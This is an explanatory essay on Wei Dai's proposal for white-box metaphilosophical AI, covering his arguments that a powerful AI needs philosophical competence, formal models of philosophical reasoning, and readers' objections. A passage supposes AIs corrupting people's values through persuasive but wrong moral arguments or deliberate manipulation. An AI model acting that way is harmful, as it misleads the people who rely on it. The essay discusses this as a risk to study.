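# Wei Dai's White-Box Metaphilosophical AI: Programming Philosophical Reasoning Directly

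## The problem the proposal answers and the options Dai listed

White-box metaphilosophical AI is a hypothetical AI programmed with an explicit algorithm for philosophical reasoning, so that it could work on philosophical questions by itself. Its builders would first have to understand philosophical reasoning well enough to write that algorithm. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, proposed the idea in 2013. Dai thinks a very powerful AI would have to act on answers to unsettled questions in ethics, decision theory and the philosophy of mind, and he offered this as one of several ways around that problem. No such algorithm exists, and the proposal so far consists of Dai's reasons for wanting one and some partial sketches of what it might contain, mostly in posts and comments on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI.

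Dai wrote the cryptographic library Crypto++ and in 1998 proposed b-money, an early design for a digital currency. He has also worked for many years on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Metaphilosophy is the study of philosophy's aims, its methods, and how it makes progress. Academic philosophers also write about metaphilosophy, but Dai's interest is more practical. He wants to know what people are doing when they do philosophy, in order to get a machine to do it well.

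Dai came to metaphilosophy by asking where each field he studied came from. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* (2023), he recalled moving from science to the philosophy of science and then to probability theory, which seemed to him an elegant account of how science works. Some puzzles remained, such as what probabilities people should assign if they might be one of several copies or are going to forget things. He looked for clues in decision theory, since John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had used it to ground probability, and found that it had unsolved problems of its own. Decision theory in turn seemed to come from philosophers doing philosophy, so he tried to understand that next.

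### Why human philosophical ability is puzzling

Dai set out an early form of the idea in *Metaphilosophical Mysteries* (2010), which discusses Friendly AI, a superintelligent AI that has good effects by design. He argued that to build one, people would have to either solve most of the outstanding philosophical problems or solve metaphilosophy and program an AI to do the rest, with only decades to do it. Metaphilosophy looked slightly easier to him, or at least fewer people had tried it.

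In most of the post, Dai addresses a question that comes before any programming, which is why human beings can do philosophy at all. As evidence that they can, he cited the history of probability and decision theory. People once had no concept of probability. They later studied gambles and expected value, then developed subjective probability and a formal theory of rational choice, and more recently began to suspect that this theory is wrong or incomplete. It is not obvious why natural selection would produce such an ability. Selection favours traits that help an animal survive and reproduce in its present surroundings, and it is hard to see how a talent for the foundations of decision theory helped foragers or early farmers.

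The ability also doesn't seem to come automatically with intelligence. Dai's example is the standard idealised reasoner of decision theory, a Bayesian expected utility maximizer. It begins with a set of hypotheses about the world and gives each hypothesis h a starting weight P(h), called its prior. When evidence e arrives, it multiplies each weight by P(e|h), the probability of that evidence if h were true, and rescales the weights so they sum to one again. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The universal prior is one well-known way to choose the starting weights. Each hypothesis is a computer program that could have generated the agent's observations, and a program n bits long gets a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁿ, so simpler worlds start with higher weights.

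An agent like this might predict and plan very well, but all its reasoning takes the prior and the updating rule for granted. Suppose the real world contained some process that no computer program can reproduce. No hypothesis on the agent's list describes such a world, so its weight starts at zero, and because updating only multiplies that weight, no amount of evidence could raise it. A human theorist looking at the same set-up could object that the list of hypotheses is too short. Dai argued that the agent could never realise that the universal prior is wrong, or that Bayesian updating is the wrong thing to do in some situations. He thought both claims were likely true but did not treat either as established.

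Dai offered three possible explanations of why humans differ from the maximizer, and did not know how to choose among them. Philosophical ability might be nearly universal among possible minds, with the maximizer a rare exception. Evolution might have produced it as a side effect of selecting for something else. Or it might be rare, and humans were lucky to get it. If nearly every sufficiently intelligent mind becomes philosophical, an AI might do so without special effort from its builders. But if humans were lucky, an AI built without attention to philosophical ability could be brilliant and still resemble the maximizer.

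Dai also could not explain why rationality seems more objective than morality. If the universal prior is mistaken, it seems mistaken for any mind, and an agent that cannot see the mistake is defective. What people call morality, however, may depend on many details of human psychology. This difference limits what his evidence can support, because the progress he pointed to comes from the part of philosophy nearest to mathematics and is weaker evidence that people can make the same sort of progress in ethics. Commenters on the post added that philosophical questions tend to leave philosophy once they have definite answers, as happened with physics, economics and later much of logic. Philosophy therefore looks less productive than it has been, though the commenters struggled to name a whole new field that had split off in the previous thirty years.

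### Why a powerful AI would need philosophy

Dai made the fuller argument three years later, in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013). He imagined an AI powerful enough to take charge of everything that humanity and its descendants could ever reach. To describe its task, he borrowed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste", which refers to the value lost when the universe's resources go unused. Dai used it more loosely, for any very large shortfall from the best available outcome.

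An AI with that task has to know which arrangements of matter are valuable. Suppose engineers could run detailed simulations of happy people on computers. Filling a galaxy with such computers might be among the best things anyone could do if the simulated people have experiences, but it would waste the galaxy if they don't. The answer depends on the philosophy of mind, and Dai held that moral philosophy depends in the same way on metaphysics, aesthetics and other areas. The AI also needs sound decision theory, epistemology and philosophy of mathematics, because a flaw in how it weighs evidence or chooses actions would distort its decisions for as long as it runs. Together, these cover all the major areas of philosophy. Dai distinguished this task from what he called AI safety, the narrower job of making sure that a particular AI causes no disaster.

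Several readers objected to the premise. One, who leaned towards negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most, rejected the goal of avoiding astronomical waste. Dai replied that preventing astronomical amounts of suffering would require solving the same philosophical problems. Another reader, cousin_it, would have been content with an AI that made people on Earth better off and left the rest of the universe for a later decision. Dai asked how such an AI would stop people from spreading into space and doing terrible things there, such as running private simulations full of suffering. In the end cousin_it thought that power over people would be enough and that the AI need not take over the universe. Such an AI would have a smaller task, but it would still have to make moral judgments about which of people's projects to prevent.

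Dai deals with moral uncertainty by giving each moral view he finds plausible a share of his time and resources. He explained that the part of him that counts value without limit had written the post and shaped its framing, and he was far from certain that this part was right. The list of open problems has lasted better than the framing. In *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a November 2025 post about risks he had tried to make clearer to other people, Dai still classed probability theory, decision theory and metaethics as philosophical problems.

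### Three ways to supply the answers

Dai saw three ways for the builders of such an AI to deal with the open problems. They could solve all of them ahead of time and code the solutions into the AI, which he called normative AI. They could build black-box metaphilosophical AI, which would use the minds of one or more human philosophers to help it with philosophical problems, so the builders wouldn't need to understand how philosophy works themselves. Or they could understand the nature of philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm, and build white-box metaphilosophical AI.

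Dai warned that an actual design might mix these approaches. He later gave the example of designers who use their partial understanding of philosophy to program an AI that learns the rest from human philosophers. He also allowed that things might go well with no special effort if every superintelligence turned out to acquire philosophical ability, but he saw no way to be confident of that in advance.

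Dai's first objection to normative AI is that the philosophical problems are hard. Philosophers have worked on some of them for centuries, and progress has been slow. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long argued for building Friendly AI, disagreed and, by Dai's account, thought the problems were not so hard relative to his own abilities. Dai's more distinctive objection is that even if philosophers worked much faster, the builders would still have to anticipate every philosophical problem the AI might meet from now until the end of the universe.

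Dai gave two examples of problems that people can already foresee. The first is that agents may be able to copy themselves. A theory of rational choice or fairness written for single, continuous persons gives little guidance to an agent that can make a thousand duplicates of itself. The second is that the AI's understanding of what the world is made of may change radically. Programmers might define value in terms of objects in today's physics, and the AI might then discover a better physics in which nothing quite corresponds to those objects. Builders can try to prepare for the problems they foresee, but Dai worried about the ones they don't, asking "what might we be missing?" An AI that has only finished answers can't work out new ones, and may keep applying an old answer where it no longer makes sense.

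A commenter who defended black-box designs objected that a normative AI would have to perform well across a wide range of environments its makers had not anticipated, and that failure would be catastrophic. The commenter therefore preferred to keep something close to a human in control for as long as possible. Dai thought black-box designs were risky too, mainly because people cannot easily test or debug what they do not understand. He expected that builders could eventually be more confident in the safety of a normative or white-box AI, though both would be harder to make. The need to foresee everything is a problem only for a purely normative AI. Builders could instead give an AI the best answers they have, along with a way to revise them and find new ones, but they would then need to know what a good way of doing that looks like, which is a metaphilosophical question.

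### The argument from philosophical difficulty

In *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, Dai (2019) expanded the list into an argument about the prospects for AI in general. Dai argued that a good long-term future depends on getting many hard philosophical questions right, and that every known way of doing so looks difficult. The essay repeats the three options from 2013 and sets a clearer standard for the white-box one, in which solving metaphilosophy means understanding philosophical reasoning as well as people now understand mathematical reasoning. Dai added two scenarios that other people had suggested. In one, humanity coordinates to halt technological progress and spends perhaps thousands or millions of years thinking the problems through. In the other, developers make AIs corrigible, meaning that the AIs accept correction and stay under their users' control, and enough of those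 users care about philosophy to make sure the questions eventually get good answers.

Dai thought he got the idea of a long reflection from an interview with the philosopher William MacAskill. His hopes for a pause have since changed. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), he argued that more time to think would not be enough, because people are also bad at philosophy, easy to manipulate and overconfident about both, and would have to fix these faults before building very powerful AI.

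A reader called Shmi objected that claiming there are only so many ways for something to happen usually shows a lack of imagination. Dai answered that he had listed the ways he and others had thought of, and had asked for more. He argued that if people look for solutions over some time and every plausible approach seems hard, that is useful evidence that the problem is hard. Shmi partly agreed and gave an example from physics on each side. After their successes with electromagnetism, physicists expected to produce a quantum theory of gravity fairly soon, but half a century later they had made very little progress. On the other side, Soviet physicists rejected a whole approach for years because of a mathematical defect in theories of the same family, yet that approach went on to produce the most precise theory in physics, though its foundations were still not in order. Shmi suspected that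 AI alignment could likewise make adequate progress with philosophical difficulties left unresolved.

Another commenter, William_S, suggested that it might be fairly easy to solve philosophical problems well enough for a pretty good future, even if the complete answers needed for an optimal future were very hard or impossible to find. He asked Dai why the argument seemed to assume that even a pretty good future was hard to reach. Dai granted that there was "a significant chance that we could just get lucky", but he did not think anyone trying to reduce the risk of a permanent catastrophe should rely on that. He thought it fairly likely that people would need at least a hundred years to solve the problems, and he saw little strategic difference between a hundred years and a million.

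To show how much might be at stake, Dai referred William_S to *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), which considers the possibility that our universe is a simulation running inside a much larger one, and that our descendants could affect what happens there. If so, they could achieve far more value than this universe allows, but could lose that chance through a philosophical mistake. They might never notice the possibility, might miscalculate what it is worth, or might not know how to value the strange beings they found there, and they could not correct these mistakes by experiment. Dai wanted AIs whose philosophical competence grows along with their other abilities, so that they could help correct their users' errors. The example is persuasive only to someone who takes the possibility of influencing other universes seriously. Dai conceded to William_S that such influence might prove impossible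 or not worthwhile, in which case nobody would lose anything by failing to understand it.

William_S found the position easier to accept after this argument, which gave him a reason to put more effort into philosophy because so much value might otherwise be lost. But he was not convinced that a pretty good future required a great deal of philosophical progress. By a pretty good future, he meant one in which humanity's descendants live happy lives and perhaps miss out on larger possibilities. Dai then pointed to a danger that does not involve other universes and would also threaten those descendants. AIs might corrupt people's values, either by accident, when an AI that is trying to help produces a wrong but extremely persuasive moral argument, or on purpose, when someone uses an AI to manipulate other people. Dai wrote that much more philosophical progress was one way to deal with this danger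 and that he did not see many others.

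## Philosophical reasoning described as a computation

Programming philosophical reasoning requires a description of it. Dai's fullest attempt at one is *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), a short post that looks at philosophy in several related ways, starting with the kind of question it deals with and ending with a rough model of its components.

### A slow method for questions that have no method

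Dai sees philosophy as what people do when they try to answer confusing questions, or questions for which they have no established method. A chemist can follow a procedure to find out what a powder is made of, but there is no such procedure for finding out whether insects matter morally.

Dai then looked to machine learning for a clue to why some questions are confusing. A machine-learning system learns from examples and often fails after a distributional shift, when its inputs no longer resemble those examples. Dai wrote that such systems extrapolate more or less at random without detecting a problem, whereas people sometimes notice one and feel confused. One of his examples was Torture vs Dust Specks, a thought experiment about whether torturing one person would be worse than putting a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eyes of an unimaginably large number of people. Ordinary moral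 experience doesn't involve such large numbers. Dai suggested that people may be able to extend their views to such a case in a principled way, or even correctly, by reasoning philosophically.

A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* thought that a Bayesian agent could do something similar. Suppose a coin lands heads 1,000 times in a row, so the agent becomes almost certain that it always lands heads. If the coin then lands tails, the agent's beliefs spread out again, which gives it reason to explore more before betting heavily. If it began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, the single tail increases the standard deviation of its estimate by about 40 per cent. This explains surprise at an unexpected observation well, but it fits Dai's ethical cases less well, because a person who hears about the dust specks has not observed anything unexpected. They lack a set of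 hypotheses to spread their belief over and have to invent some.

Dai thought philosophy might be able to solve problems of any kind. His only support for this was that he saw no reason to think otherwise, which is weak. He had better evidence that philosophy is slow, since philosophers have already spent centuries on some problems. He added that one person could spend a whole life on a single problem without gaining much confidence in an answer. In his view, this slowness explains why unfamiliar situations are still dangerous for people, who seem to have a general way of dealing with them but can't use it quickly.

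It makes sense to use a slow, general method to find faster ones, and Dai argued that philosophers have historically done this. They stopped trying to settle individual scientific questions and worked on how science should be done. They developed logic instead of solving mathematical problems one by one, and decision theory instead of advising on each choice. The next step would be to use philosophy to look for a faster way of doing philosophy.

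One commenter argued that philosophers are only good at posing questions and breaking them into parts that a science can work on. This is a stronger claim than the observation that questions tend to stop counting as philosophy once they are answered. If it is true, an AI with an algorithm for posing questions would still need another way to answer them, and the question of what is valuable has not become part of any science.

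### How many rounds a debate needs

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them as they get larger. Dai thought philosophy would rank high on any such measure, because a method that can solve every problem in a very large class must be able to solve the hardest ones. One measure he had in mind was the number of rounds of debate needed to settle a question.

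*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives a formal version of that measure. It proposes training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge. Each system gives an answer, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

To see what extra rounds could add, the paper replaces the human judge with a computer program, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. With no debate, H answers the question q by itself, and it can handle the problems in the class P, which computers can solve in polynomial time. If one debater may offer a supporting statement x, the answer is yes when some x makes H accept. This gives the class NP, whose problems may be hard to solve but have solutions that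 are easy to check. If an opponent may then reply with a statement y, the answer is yes when some x survives every possible reply:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

Each round adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Complexity theorists believe that the extra rounds add power, but they have not proved it.

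Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, and Bob thinks she is wrong. Alice must also say how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of these figures is wrong too. Bob picks a half with a wrong figure, Alice splits it again, and they continue until a single number is left. The judge then only has to check whether that number is prime. If both debaters play perfectly, about a hundred exchanges settle a claim about more than 10³⁰ numbers.

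Dai compared mathematics with NP because a mathematician settles a dispute by producing a proof that others can check, perhaps with another round or two to find and repair flaws. Philosophy seemed to him the opposite, since there may be no fixed number of rounds that is enough for all its problems. A commenter suggested that this is because mathematicians agree on a small set of permitted steps, so they can check each step of a proof quickly. Philosophers have no such set, and any step they take may be open to an argument that nobody has thought of yet, which may itself be open to another. The commenter did not know whether philosophers would one day find axioms that settle all their problems.

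Irving and colleagues warn that their complexity results are only analogies, even for debates between AIs, and the analogy to philosophy is looser still. In the formal model, the judge is right about the last statement by definition, whereas philosophers also disagree about how to judge. One commenter argued that philosophers can't avoid relying on intuition, because even the axioms of logic rest on intuitive appeal and experimental results need interpreting. We also can't tell from philosophy's long history how many rounds of debate its problems need. Real philosophers pursue many lines of argument at once, dropping some and returning to them centuries later, while two perfect debaters would follow a single line to its end. A dispute that has lasted two thousand years might therefore take perfect debaters only a few rounds.

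Another commenter rejected Dai's conclusion about complexity, arguing that philosophy has to find out how to solve problems but doesn't have to solve all of them, or the hardest of them, itself. Dai's own history of science and logic supports this objection. A programmer can quickly write a program that finds the best move in chess by trying every possible continuation, although running it would take longer than anyone could wait. The difficulty of the problems that philosophers hand over is therefore weak evidence of how difficult philosophy is.

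Philosophy is still hard, because someone has to decide whether a proposed method is the right one, and there is no established way to check this for a question such as how to weigh one person's interests against another's. Philosophers also have to keep working directly on every question that nobody has found a method for. Dai may be right that philosophy is a very demanding kind of computation, but he can't show this by pointing to the hardest problems it covers.

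### Answers that can always change

Dai found a closer model of philosophical reasoning in the general Turing machines that Schmidhuber described in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000). A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to fixed rules. Normally it solves a problem by printing the right answer and stopping. A general Turing machine may edit its earlier output and never has to stop. Its output converges if each symbol eventually stops changing. Such a machine can solve a problem by converging on the right answer, even if nothing indicates when it has reached it.

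The halting problem, which is to work out whether a given program will eventually stop, shows what this allows. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer correctly in every case and then stop. A general Turing machine can print "never halts", then simulate the program one step at a time and change its answer to "halts" if the program stops. The answer is right from the start if the program never stops, and if the program stops after five million steps, the answer is wrong until the simulation reaches that point and right from then on.

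The machine's final answer is always correct, but an observer can't always tell whether the current answer is final. An answer of "halts" is final, but while the answer is "never halts", the program could still stop at the next step. An observer can reasonably grow more confident in "never halts" as the simulation runs on. However, no program can calculate, for every case, how long is long enough to be certain, because anyone could then solve the halting problem by waiting that long.

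For some problems, the machine may revise its answer more than once. In another of Schmidhuber's examples, the question is whether a computer will read exactly the string of symbols it has been given and no more. The general machine prints "no", changes this to "yes" once the computer has read the last symbol, and goes back to "no" if the computer tries to read another. Adding a second machine to supervise the first doesn't remove the uncertainty, because Schmidhuber proved that no general Turing machine can always determine whether another's output will settle, even if the supervisor may also revise its answer finitely many times.

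Chernov and Schmidhuber note that general Turing machines can compute exactly what an ordinary computer could with an oracle that always answered the halting problem correctly. But they still can't solve every problem, and Burgin used this in *The Rise and Fall of the Church-Turing Thesis* (2002) to argue against the idea that trial and error can solve anything. So if philosophy works like a general Turing machine, it can't be general in the strict sense of being able to solve every problem.

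Dai argued that philosophers, too, keep changing their minds as they encounter new arguments, and never really know when they have reached a correct answer. A commenter cited the theory that knowledge is justified true belief as a rare case of agreement in philosophy, which lasted 2,300 years until Edmund Gettier thought of counterexamples in 1963. By that account, the theory would have looked long settled in 1960. Long agreement is therefore not enough to make a philosophical answer trustworthy, though it counts for more if capable people have spent that time looking hard for objections.

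The comparison also assumes that philosophy converges, and that it converges on the right answer. A general Turing machine must do both to solve a problem, but nobody has shown that philosophy does either. Philosophers might go back and forth forever or settle on a mistake. One commenter proposed extracting philosophy from language models by studying the positions they tend to settle into, but added that such a fixed point might be more like dogma.

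Dai asked what people would do if a general Turing machine were their only means of solving very important problems. They would try to reverse-engineer it and make copies, which for philosophy would mean the white-box approach. If they couldn't, they would protect it, for instance by stopping technological progress, or by having AIs take their goals from simulated people living in a safe virtual environment. They might also try to imitate it by training a machine-learning system on its visible behaviour. But Dai thought the machine might have an internal state that nobody could observe, and that people who didn't understand the original would have no good way of knowing whether the imitation would converge on the same answers.

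### The three-part model

To make these difficulties more concrete, Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three parts. The reasoner proposes new ideas, arguments and counterarguments, evaluates existing ones, and updates a hidden state based on past arguments. That update changes how it later proposes and evaluates.

Dai gave no equations, but the cycle can be written in symbols. Let R be the record of arguments so far and s the hidden state. The reasoner draws a new argument a from a probability distribution P(a | R, s), gives each argument a score V(a | R, s), replaces s with a new state U(R, s), and repeats. Because s appears in all three expressions, a change in the hidden state can affect which arguments the reasoner produces, how it scores them, and what its next state is.

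Dai gave no worked example, but Gettier's counterexamples can serve as one. In the best-known case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones will get a job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith gets the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief was justified and true, yet most philosophers judge that it wasn't knowledge.

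Gettier proposed the case. Other philosophers evaluated it, and most gave up the old definition. They also began to look for beliefs that are true by luck, which is the kind of change Dai assigned to the hidden state. This habit isn't recorded in the journals with the definitions and counterexamples, and can only be inferred from its effects. It affected what philosophers proposed next, such as an extra condition that knowledge must not rest on a false belief, and further counterexamples to that condition. It also affected their evaluations, because they now considered any new definition that ignored luck inadequate from the start.

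Dai used the model to examine a possible shortcut. Engineers might train a system to evaluate arguments as people do, then use standard optimisation methods to search for the arguments it rates most highly, perhaps with precautions against adversarial examples, which are inputs that exploit a learned system's mistakes. Dai thought this had some chance of working well, but it leaves out the hidden state and the way people propose arguments. He thought both would be very hard or impossible to capture with machine learning, because nobody can observe the hidden state and there is too little training data on how people propose arguments. Without a deeper understanding of metaphilosophy, he saw no reason to be confident that the shortcut would avoid disaster, especially in the long run.

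The Gettier case shows why the omissions could matter. An evaluator trained on philosophers' judgments from 1960, and never updated, might keep giving high scores to definitions that those philosophers would soon have rejected. An unrestricted search could also find arguments very unlike any that people had produced, and the evaluator's training would give little reason to trust its scores for them.

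Dai's claim that machine learning can't capture the missing parts is less secure. A hidden state can leave evidence, and statisticians routinely use effects to estimate causes they can't observe. A system trained on decades of philosophical papers could learn something about how philosophers changed after Gettier. The shortage of data is also less severe if a system can learn from other subjects how to propose arguments, and language models are trained on far more than philosophy. An AI also doesn't need to copy every feature of human reasoning, since some of a philosopher's hidden state is probably prejudice or fashion that a better reasoner would do without.

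His worry about checking the result is harder to answer. Two systems could reproduce the whole history of philosophy equally well and still respond differently to an unfamiliar argument. We couldn't tell from that history alone which system reasons as people would, let alone which reasons well. More data would narrow the possibilities, but the builders would be relying on the system in exactly the situations the data doesn't cover.

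Richard Ngo (2020), an AI researcher, raised a more basic objection in a discussion beneath *AGIs as collectives*. Ngo wrote that most or perhaps all of Dai's descriptions would apply equally well to any thinking or reasoning, and that the three-part model also describes choosing the next move in chess. A chess player thinks of possible moves, evaluates them, and becomes a different player through experience. A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* similarly complained that the concept of metaphilosophy is so broad that anyone who thinks hard enough about any problem will reach it.

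Ngo is right that nothing in the model's three parts is peculiar to philosophy, and Dai did not answer the chess example in that exchange. If philosophy is a general way of solving problems, some overlap with other thinking is expected, but a programmer would still need to know what makes it different. Dai's earlier descriptions help identify the difference. The rules of chess determine who has won, so a player who evaluates positions badly will lose games and can learn from the losses. Irving and colleagues make a related point about Go, where even a novice can judge between two expert moves by letting the experts play to the end and counting the score. Philosophers have no agreed final score, so when their standards of evaluation change, they can only tell whether the standards have improved by doing more philosophy.

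Ngo also doubted that a "solution" to metaphilosophy was a meaningful idea. He imagined someone a thousand years ago claiming that progress on "metatheology" was the most important task in the world, and he wanted a description of metaphilosophy clear enough to rule out that kind of mistake. He had asked whether Dai's remarks about endless debate and general Turing machines meant only that nobody can ever be certain of anything. They mean somewhat more than that, because a checked proof gives mathematicians a recognised place to stop, which philosophers usually lack. Dai's standard for a solution is that people should understand philosophy as well as they understand mathematics. This sets how good the understanding must be, but leaves open how a reasoner should choose what to propose, what should count as a good argument, and which changes in the reasoner's standards would be improvements.

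## Whether the description can become a program

A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* asked how anyone could know that they had solved metaphilosophy, and suggested that researchers instead build better and better models of philosophical reasoning, checking them against one another and against human reasoning that the models had not learned from. If most of the models accepted a proposed answer, people could act on it. Dai thought this much riskier than a real solution, because every model might get whole classes of philosophical problems wrong that nobody had thought to test. By a solution he meant understanding what people do when they do philosophy, or what they should be doing, at least as well as we now understand doing mathematics or science.

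The words "should be doing" make the standard harder to meet. In the discussion of *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai said he wanted a theory of ideal philosophical reasoning, because people do a lot of bad philosophy and often can't recognise the good kind. His example was Newcomb's problem, in which you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one holding a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. Many professional philosophers would take both, since the million is either already there or it isn't. Dai thinks they are wrong, so a program that reproduced professional opinion would fail his test. Philosophers who take both boxes would in turn reject a program that agreed with Dai.

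### What the formal account of science leaves out

Solomonoff induction is the usual example of a formal account of scientific reasoning. Arbital's online tutorial *Solomonoff induction* describes it as using Bayesian updating to predict a sequence. Its starting weights come from the universal prior. No computer can carry it out exactly, so even with an equally good account of philosophy, builders would still need to find a workable approximation.

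Dai has long thought that this account of science is also incomplete. In a 2005 mailing list message, *is induction unformalizable?*, he imagined aliens selling sealed boxes that they say solve the halting problem, answering one question per hour. Scientists run every test they can think of on a free sample and find nothing wrong. A person might begin to believe the aliens, but a Solomonoff reasoner never could, because none of the programs it uses as hypotheses behaves like such a box.

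The obvious repair is to write the hypotheses in a richer language that can describe such boxes. Dai argued in *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* (2012) that every such repair leaves a new gap. He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski's theorem that no sufficiently strong formal language can define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it could express a sentence that asserts its own falsehood. If the aliens offered a device that tells true sentences of the richer language from false ones, that language would have no finite description of the device. A reasoner using the language would therefore give the aliens' claim a probability of zero, while a human would give it a small positive one. A still richer language could describe this device but not the corresponding device for its own sentences.

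Dai's other argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns phrases such as "the smallest number that nobody can name in under twenty words". Take any probability distribution P over the whole numbers, and let x be the smallest number to which P gives a probability below 1/3^^^3, where 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents containing more than seven trillion threes. This definition is a short description of x, so a rule that favours simple things should give x a much higher probability than 1/3^^^3. P does not, so P can't be the correct formal version of the rule.

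Commenters pointed out that the description of x includes a description of P, which might be very long. But the description of P would need far more bits than there are atoms in the observable universe to justify giving x so low a probability, and nobody could write such a P down. Another commenter objected that Solomonoff induction only counts descriptions from which a computer could calculate x. Dai asked how anyone could be sure that the laws of physics don't allow a device that finds x by other means.

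A stronger reply is that the reasoner might not need the right beliefs. Ben's reply to Dai, *RE: is induction unformalizable?* (2005), argued that such paradoxes never arise within the experience of any finite system. One commenter on the 2012 post showed how this could work for the halting box. "Trust the box's answers" is a computable rule, and Solomonoff induction would learn it from the box's record without ever representing the hypothesis that the box really solves the halting problem. Dai himself had listed as an open question whether the method might be good enough in practice despite its wrong beliefs.

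These arguments count against programs with a fixed language for hypotheses and a single rule for updating them, which is the kind of program people know how to specify. They don't prove that philosophy can't be programmed. If a computer could simulate the human brain, then some program can do whatever people do when they notice that a list of hypotheses is too short.

### Values inside the reasoning

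Solomonoff induction also depends on a choice of programming language, for which it provides no justification. It measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of the shortest program for it, and that length depends on the language. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but the constant can be arbitrarily large for some pairs, so someone has to decide which language makes the right hypotheses simple.

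A commenter on *Three Approaches to "Friendliness"* thought that choices like this run through all of philosophy, and therefore doubted that white-box metaphilosophical AI is possible. The commenter's main example was the Repugnant Conclusion. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed that some plausible assumptions about populations imply that a huge number of people with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of very happy people. Philosophers looked for an assumption to give up because this conclusion clashed with their values, not because it broke a rule of logic. Builders could program the same resistance into an AI only if they already understood human values thoroughly, but the AI was supposed to work those out. The commenter saw the same pattern in decision theory, where people begin with a sense of what winning means, and in epistemology, where they begin with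 standards for truth.

The commenter traced the difficulty to classification and cited Satosi Watanabe, who proved that logic alone does not make any two things more alike than any other two. Suppose there are two swans and a duckling, and any way of picking out some of the three birds counts as a property. The swans share exactly two properties, being a swan and being one of the three birds. The first swan and the duckling also share exactly two, being one of that pair and being one of the three birds. The swans are more alike only if some properties matter more than others, and the reasoner has to supply that judgment. The commenter concluded that a white-box design would become a mixture of the other two options, with the builders writing in some values and taking the rest from human minds.

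This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to derive ethics from logic. It is less serious for a program that takes people's moral reactions as evidence and has an explicit method for weighing them. Some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion and distrust the reaction against it, so it is unclear when a reaction should override an argument and when it should give way. The program's builders might understand how to decide this even if the reactions themselves came from people, which would be a mixed design of the kind Dai had allowed for from the start.

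As an alternative, the commenter suggested finding out what learning mechanisms evolution gave people and what each was for, then building mechanisms that draw similar inferences. This would give builders some insight into what they were copying, though they would probably copy human mistakes too.

### Whether the particular problems come first

Other readers doubted that people could solve metaphilosophy before they had solved a lot of philosophy. One compared Dai's plan to that of a person who can't understand mathematics and proposes to work on meta-mathematics instead. In the same discussion of *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy*, another argued that if we had good reason to believe that some computation would solve a hard philosophical problem, we would already know a lot about that problem or others like it. The same commenter added that automating a task is usually harder than doing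 it. People could walk long before they could program a robot to walk, and they discovered electricity without being able to specify a reasoner that would have discovered it.

The same commenter described how metaphilosophy might nevertheless be solved. A community of philosophers would make large, technically skilled advances on many separate problems. They would notice that a few "generators" produce many of the solutions, even in different fields. A generator might, for instance, translate a problem into one of several standard forms and then solve the standard form. If the philosophers also found reasons to think the generators would work on problems nobody has studied yet, the generators would be a solution to metaphilosophy.

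Dai thought their positions were close, but he gave more weight to other routes. He argued that a general class of problems can be easier to understand than a particular problem in it. For example, someone who doesn't understand a complicated decision could still program an AI with a good decision theory and let it decide. He also replied that people already have the ability in question, since they do philosophy now, though very slowly.

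The second reply doesn't help much, because walking is an ability that people had and couldn't describe. The point about decision theory is better, but people studied particular gambles long before anyone had a general theory of rational choice. People may have to work through some cases to find a general theory, even if the theory then applies far beyond them. Nobody knows how many cases philosophy would need. If the number is large, the white-box approach would face much of the difficulty that made normative AI look hopeless to Dai, although its builders wouldn't have to foresee every problem.

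### Whether there is a method to find

A commenter on *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy* suggested that there might be no correct way to do philosophy, just as there may be no correct preferences, and that people might be making things up based on their background and surroundings. The commenter still thought it worth checking for something deeper, since the study of computation turned out to have a deep unity. Dai agreed that this was a definite possibility and wished more people would study it.

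Another reader argued that Dai's project would be more necessary if there were no correct method. If philosophy has right answers, a capable AI might find them for itself. If it doesn't, people have to decide which ways of reasoning they endorse before they hand these questions to something smarter than they are, because the AI's intelligence can't make that decision for them. The first commenter called this a reasonable position. But it changes the project's aim from discovering how philosophy works to choosing how it should be done, and different groups might choose differently.

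Philosophy may also have good methods but none of its own. One commenter doubted that "philosophy" is a natural category and preferred to start from a general theory of agents, in which an agent reasoning about philosophy would be a special case. Informally, the commenter considered an answer good if it seemed intuitive, consistent and economical after enough reflection. In a formal theory, economy would become a prior that favours simple hypotheses, and intuition would be the part of its reasoning that the agent can't inspect. Another reader replied that intuitions vary between people, which is one reason philosophers disagree.

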